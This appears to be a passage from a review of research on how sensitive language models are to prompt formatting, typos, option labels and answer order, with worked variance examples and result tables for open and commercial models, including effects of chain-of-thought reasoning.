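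Larger size did not help on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Edits to words reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs no longer ran. Because the models failed to repair the text, the low scores are weak evidence about whether they could solve the problems.

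#### Dividing the variance between questions and prompts

A drop in accuracy can hide answers that change in both directions, so Romanou and colleagues also measured how much the result on each question varies. They enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in a grid of questions and prompt versions. The variance of the whole grid then splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

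Here is an invented grid with four questions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.109. The variance between the four question averages is 0.137. These add up to 0.246, the variance of all 16 entries. The brittleness score is the within-question share of that total, 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

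By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, large and small, and for over a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because the tests didn't repeat any prompt.

The score is also a poor guide to whether stronger models are steadier. Suppose a stronger model answers four questions, each in four versions, and gets only one of the 16 answers wrong. Its brittleness is 80%, because its results hardly vary in any other way. A model that guesses afresh every time would also get a high score. Romanou and colleagues found that prompts caused more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest the reason is that models have nearly mastered these tests, but guessing seems at least as likely a reason on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

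### How words combine under different templates

Tests that check only a model's final answer can miss changes in how it reaches that answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for such changes in 50 open models. They asked questions from ARC and MMLU in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They measured how the words in a question combine to support the right answer, and whether the template changes these combinations.

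Their method masks some of the words and records *v*, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right answer. For two words, the interaction is what the pair contributes beyond the words taken singly:

interaction = *v*(both words) − *v*(first word only) − *v*(second word only) + *v*(neither word)

Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. If *v* were 1.5 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.3 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction would be 1.0. Larger groups of words have longer formulas of the same kind.

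To compare two templates, Qin and colleagues score each sizeable interaction by dividing its change by the average of its two absolute values. The score is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if its sign reverses. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing the template moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, for a score of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, for a score of 2.

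The average sensitivity score ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Within each series, larger models scored lower. Almost all instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions, and adding even one worked example to the prompt lowered the score considerably. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models, even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token.

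This is the most consistent evidence that sensitivity falls with model size, but sensitivity remains high. Even where the final answer stayed the same, most of the sizeable interactions between words changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. The answer can evidently survive such changes when its margin is large enough to absorb them.

Larger size, instruction tuning and worked examples mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words stayed unstable, and Qin and colleagues infer that complex patterns are hard for models to make robust. Some of this instability may come from simple arithmetic, because the formula for an interaction among *k* words adds and subtracts 2^*k* outputs. If a new template shifts each output by a small independent amount, the typical error in the interaction is twice the typical shift for two words and 32 times for ten.

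### Labels and separators in questions about images

Models that answer questions about pictures show no consistent trend. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, combined four kinds of option label (such as A and I), four ways of marking off the label (such as "A." and "(A)") and three separators between options. This gave 48 formats. They rotated the options to cancel the effect of order. For three pairs of larger and smaller models, they report these accuracies on V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images:

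| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

(The text of the paper gives 7.1 points for the smaller Qwen, but its lowest and highest scores are 9.1 points apart.)

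In the Qwen family, the larger model had a much smaller spread in accuracy across formats, though the smaller model still beat it in 7 of the 48. In the Gemma family, the larger model had the larger spread. This is less surprising given that the small model was right only a third of the time, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In the GPT-5.2 family, accuracy rose by ten points while the spread stayed the same, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically reduce the spread.

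Rosenthal and colleagues trace some of the variation to tokenizers that merge an option's letter and the bracket next to it into a single token. Models with such tokenizers often did worse in the affected formats. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the labels separate, and the smaller Gemma varied least of the seven models in the main study. Adding parameters doesn't remove this cause, because a larger model with the same tokenizer still receives the merged tokens and has to learn to handle them during training.

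### Fewer flips or only fewer mistakes?

More accurate models tend to change their answers less often when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate across 446 model-benchmark pairs. The flip rate on one benchmark had an average correlation of −0.89 with accuracy on five others, so models that are stronger in general also flip less.

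Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because high accuracy limits how often a model can flip. To find out how much, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by the highest rate possible at that accuracy. They then shuffled these ratios at random among the combinations and recalculated the flip rates. Shuffling keeps the upper limit in place but destroys any other connection with accuracy. These are the correlations on tests with four options:

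| Accuracy | Observed correlation | After shuffling (middle 95% of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 75%, where the limit applies | −0.94 | −0.96 to −0.94 |
| 75% or below, where it doesn't | −0.88 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

Above 75% accuracy, the limit explains the whole correlation. The ratio had almost no correlation with accuracy there (0.04), so a model with half as many wrong answers tends to have about half as many flips. Strong models usually score in this range on older tests such as MMLU, so their low flip rates on those tests are poor evidence that answer order affects them less.

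Below 75%, accuracy doesn't limit the flip rate, but flips still fall steeply as accuracy rises. Ok and colleagues conclude that the limit can't fully explain the trend, but allow that correctness might affect flips in other ways. For example, if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among four options, nearly every question it guesses will flip, so its flip rate will be about four thirds of its error rate, or roughly 66% at 50% accuracy and 40% at 70%. Learning more answers would then produce the observed trend without any change in how the model responds to order.

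The letter preferences themselves seem to weaken much less. Positional skew, which reflects those preferences, had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy. More accurate models flip far less often, but their remaining flips are only somewhat less lopsided. This resembles the two invented models with equal preferences and different margins. Instruction tuning can have a similar effect. The tuned version of a model usually flips less than the base version, but in some pairs its remaining flips are so concentrated on certain letters that the overall imbalance between letters grows.

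### Asking the newest closed models twice

Ok and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models, whose answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. They asked each model 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotations, and requested a one-letter reply. They then repeated the questions with the options in their original order.

| Model | Flip rate, four rotations | Changed answers, same order twice | Changed answers, two different orders |
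|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Sol and Terra changed their answers about as often when the options were reordered as when the same question was asked again. Only Luna changed its answer clearly more often with reordering than with repetition, by about 4 points. A conservative test detected no bias towards particular letters in any of the three.

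The flip rates look larger because they compare four answers instead of two. If a model's answers to a question vary at random between two options, four answers disagree 1.75 to 2 times as often as two do. Random variation alone would therefore give Terra a flip rate of 10.9% to 12.4%, and the observed rate was 11.6%. It would give Sol a rate of 3.0% to 3.4% and Luna 29.4% to 33.6%, both slightly below the rates Ok and colleagues observed.

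For two of these models, any effect of answer order is now too small to distinguish from the model's ordinary inconsistency, although an effect of about one percentage point could go undetected with 535 questions. Flip rates for commercial models are therefore hard to interpret unless the same prompts are also repeated unchanged. A tester who saw only Luna's 34.2% flip rate would conclude that it is extremely sensitive to order, when most of those flips could happen even if the order stayed the same.

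### Whether reasoning makes answers steadier

Writing out a chain of thought could help a model work out what a garbled question means before it answers, and it could widen the margin between the leading options. But an early misreading could spread through every later step.

Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, the edits to words that hurt it most:

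| | Unedited | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

In this test, chain-of-thought reasoning made the edits' effect on Claude's accuracy smaller by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The difference is statistically significant, but it disappears after allowing for Claude's higher accuracy with reasoning. The edits raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning, an increase of 35%, and from 7.0% to 9.4% with reasoning, an increase of 34%.

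Claude's accuracy of 92% without a chain of thought is much higher than the 78.6% in the main results. The analysis that produced the 92% figure leaves out questions whose answers the software couldn't extract, and it may also weight the benchmarks differently. If extraction failures lowered Claude's main score, they may also have contributed to the drops in the main table. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests also allowed models to reason before answering, so the main results may include answers given with reasoning.

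To see when reasoning helps, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. The edits lowered the rating by two to three points, and correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the edit leaves the reasoning intact. This is plausible, but GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so it may have given higher ratings to reasoning that led towards that answer. That would produce the same link between ratings and correct answers.

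The study tested GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so the model's average drop of 5.1 points doesn't show how sensitive it is when it reasons at length. Both commercial models in the study date from 2025.

Ok and colleagues also ran many of their open models with a chain of thought, to check that their analysis didn't depend on first-token scoring. The skew was again somewhat lower in more accurate models (a correlation of −0.22), but they don't compare flip rates with and without reasoning. Five of the models were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Ok and colleagues don't compare each of these with the model it started from, because that training differs from ordinary instruction tuning.

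Reasoning can even create an order effect, as it probably did in the counting task with 2,000 short texts, where models often stopped partway through the list.

None of these experiments turns reasoning on and off while changing only the separators or the order of the answer options. A clean test would give one model the same questions in every rotation, with and without reasoning, and repeat each prompt several times. It would then compare the number of flips per wrong answer, so that neither random variation nor higher accuracy could be mistaken for steadiness.
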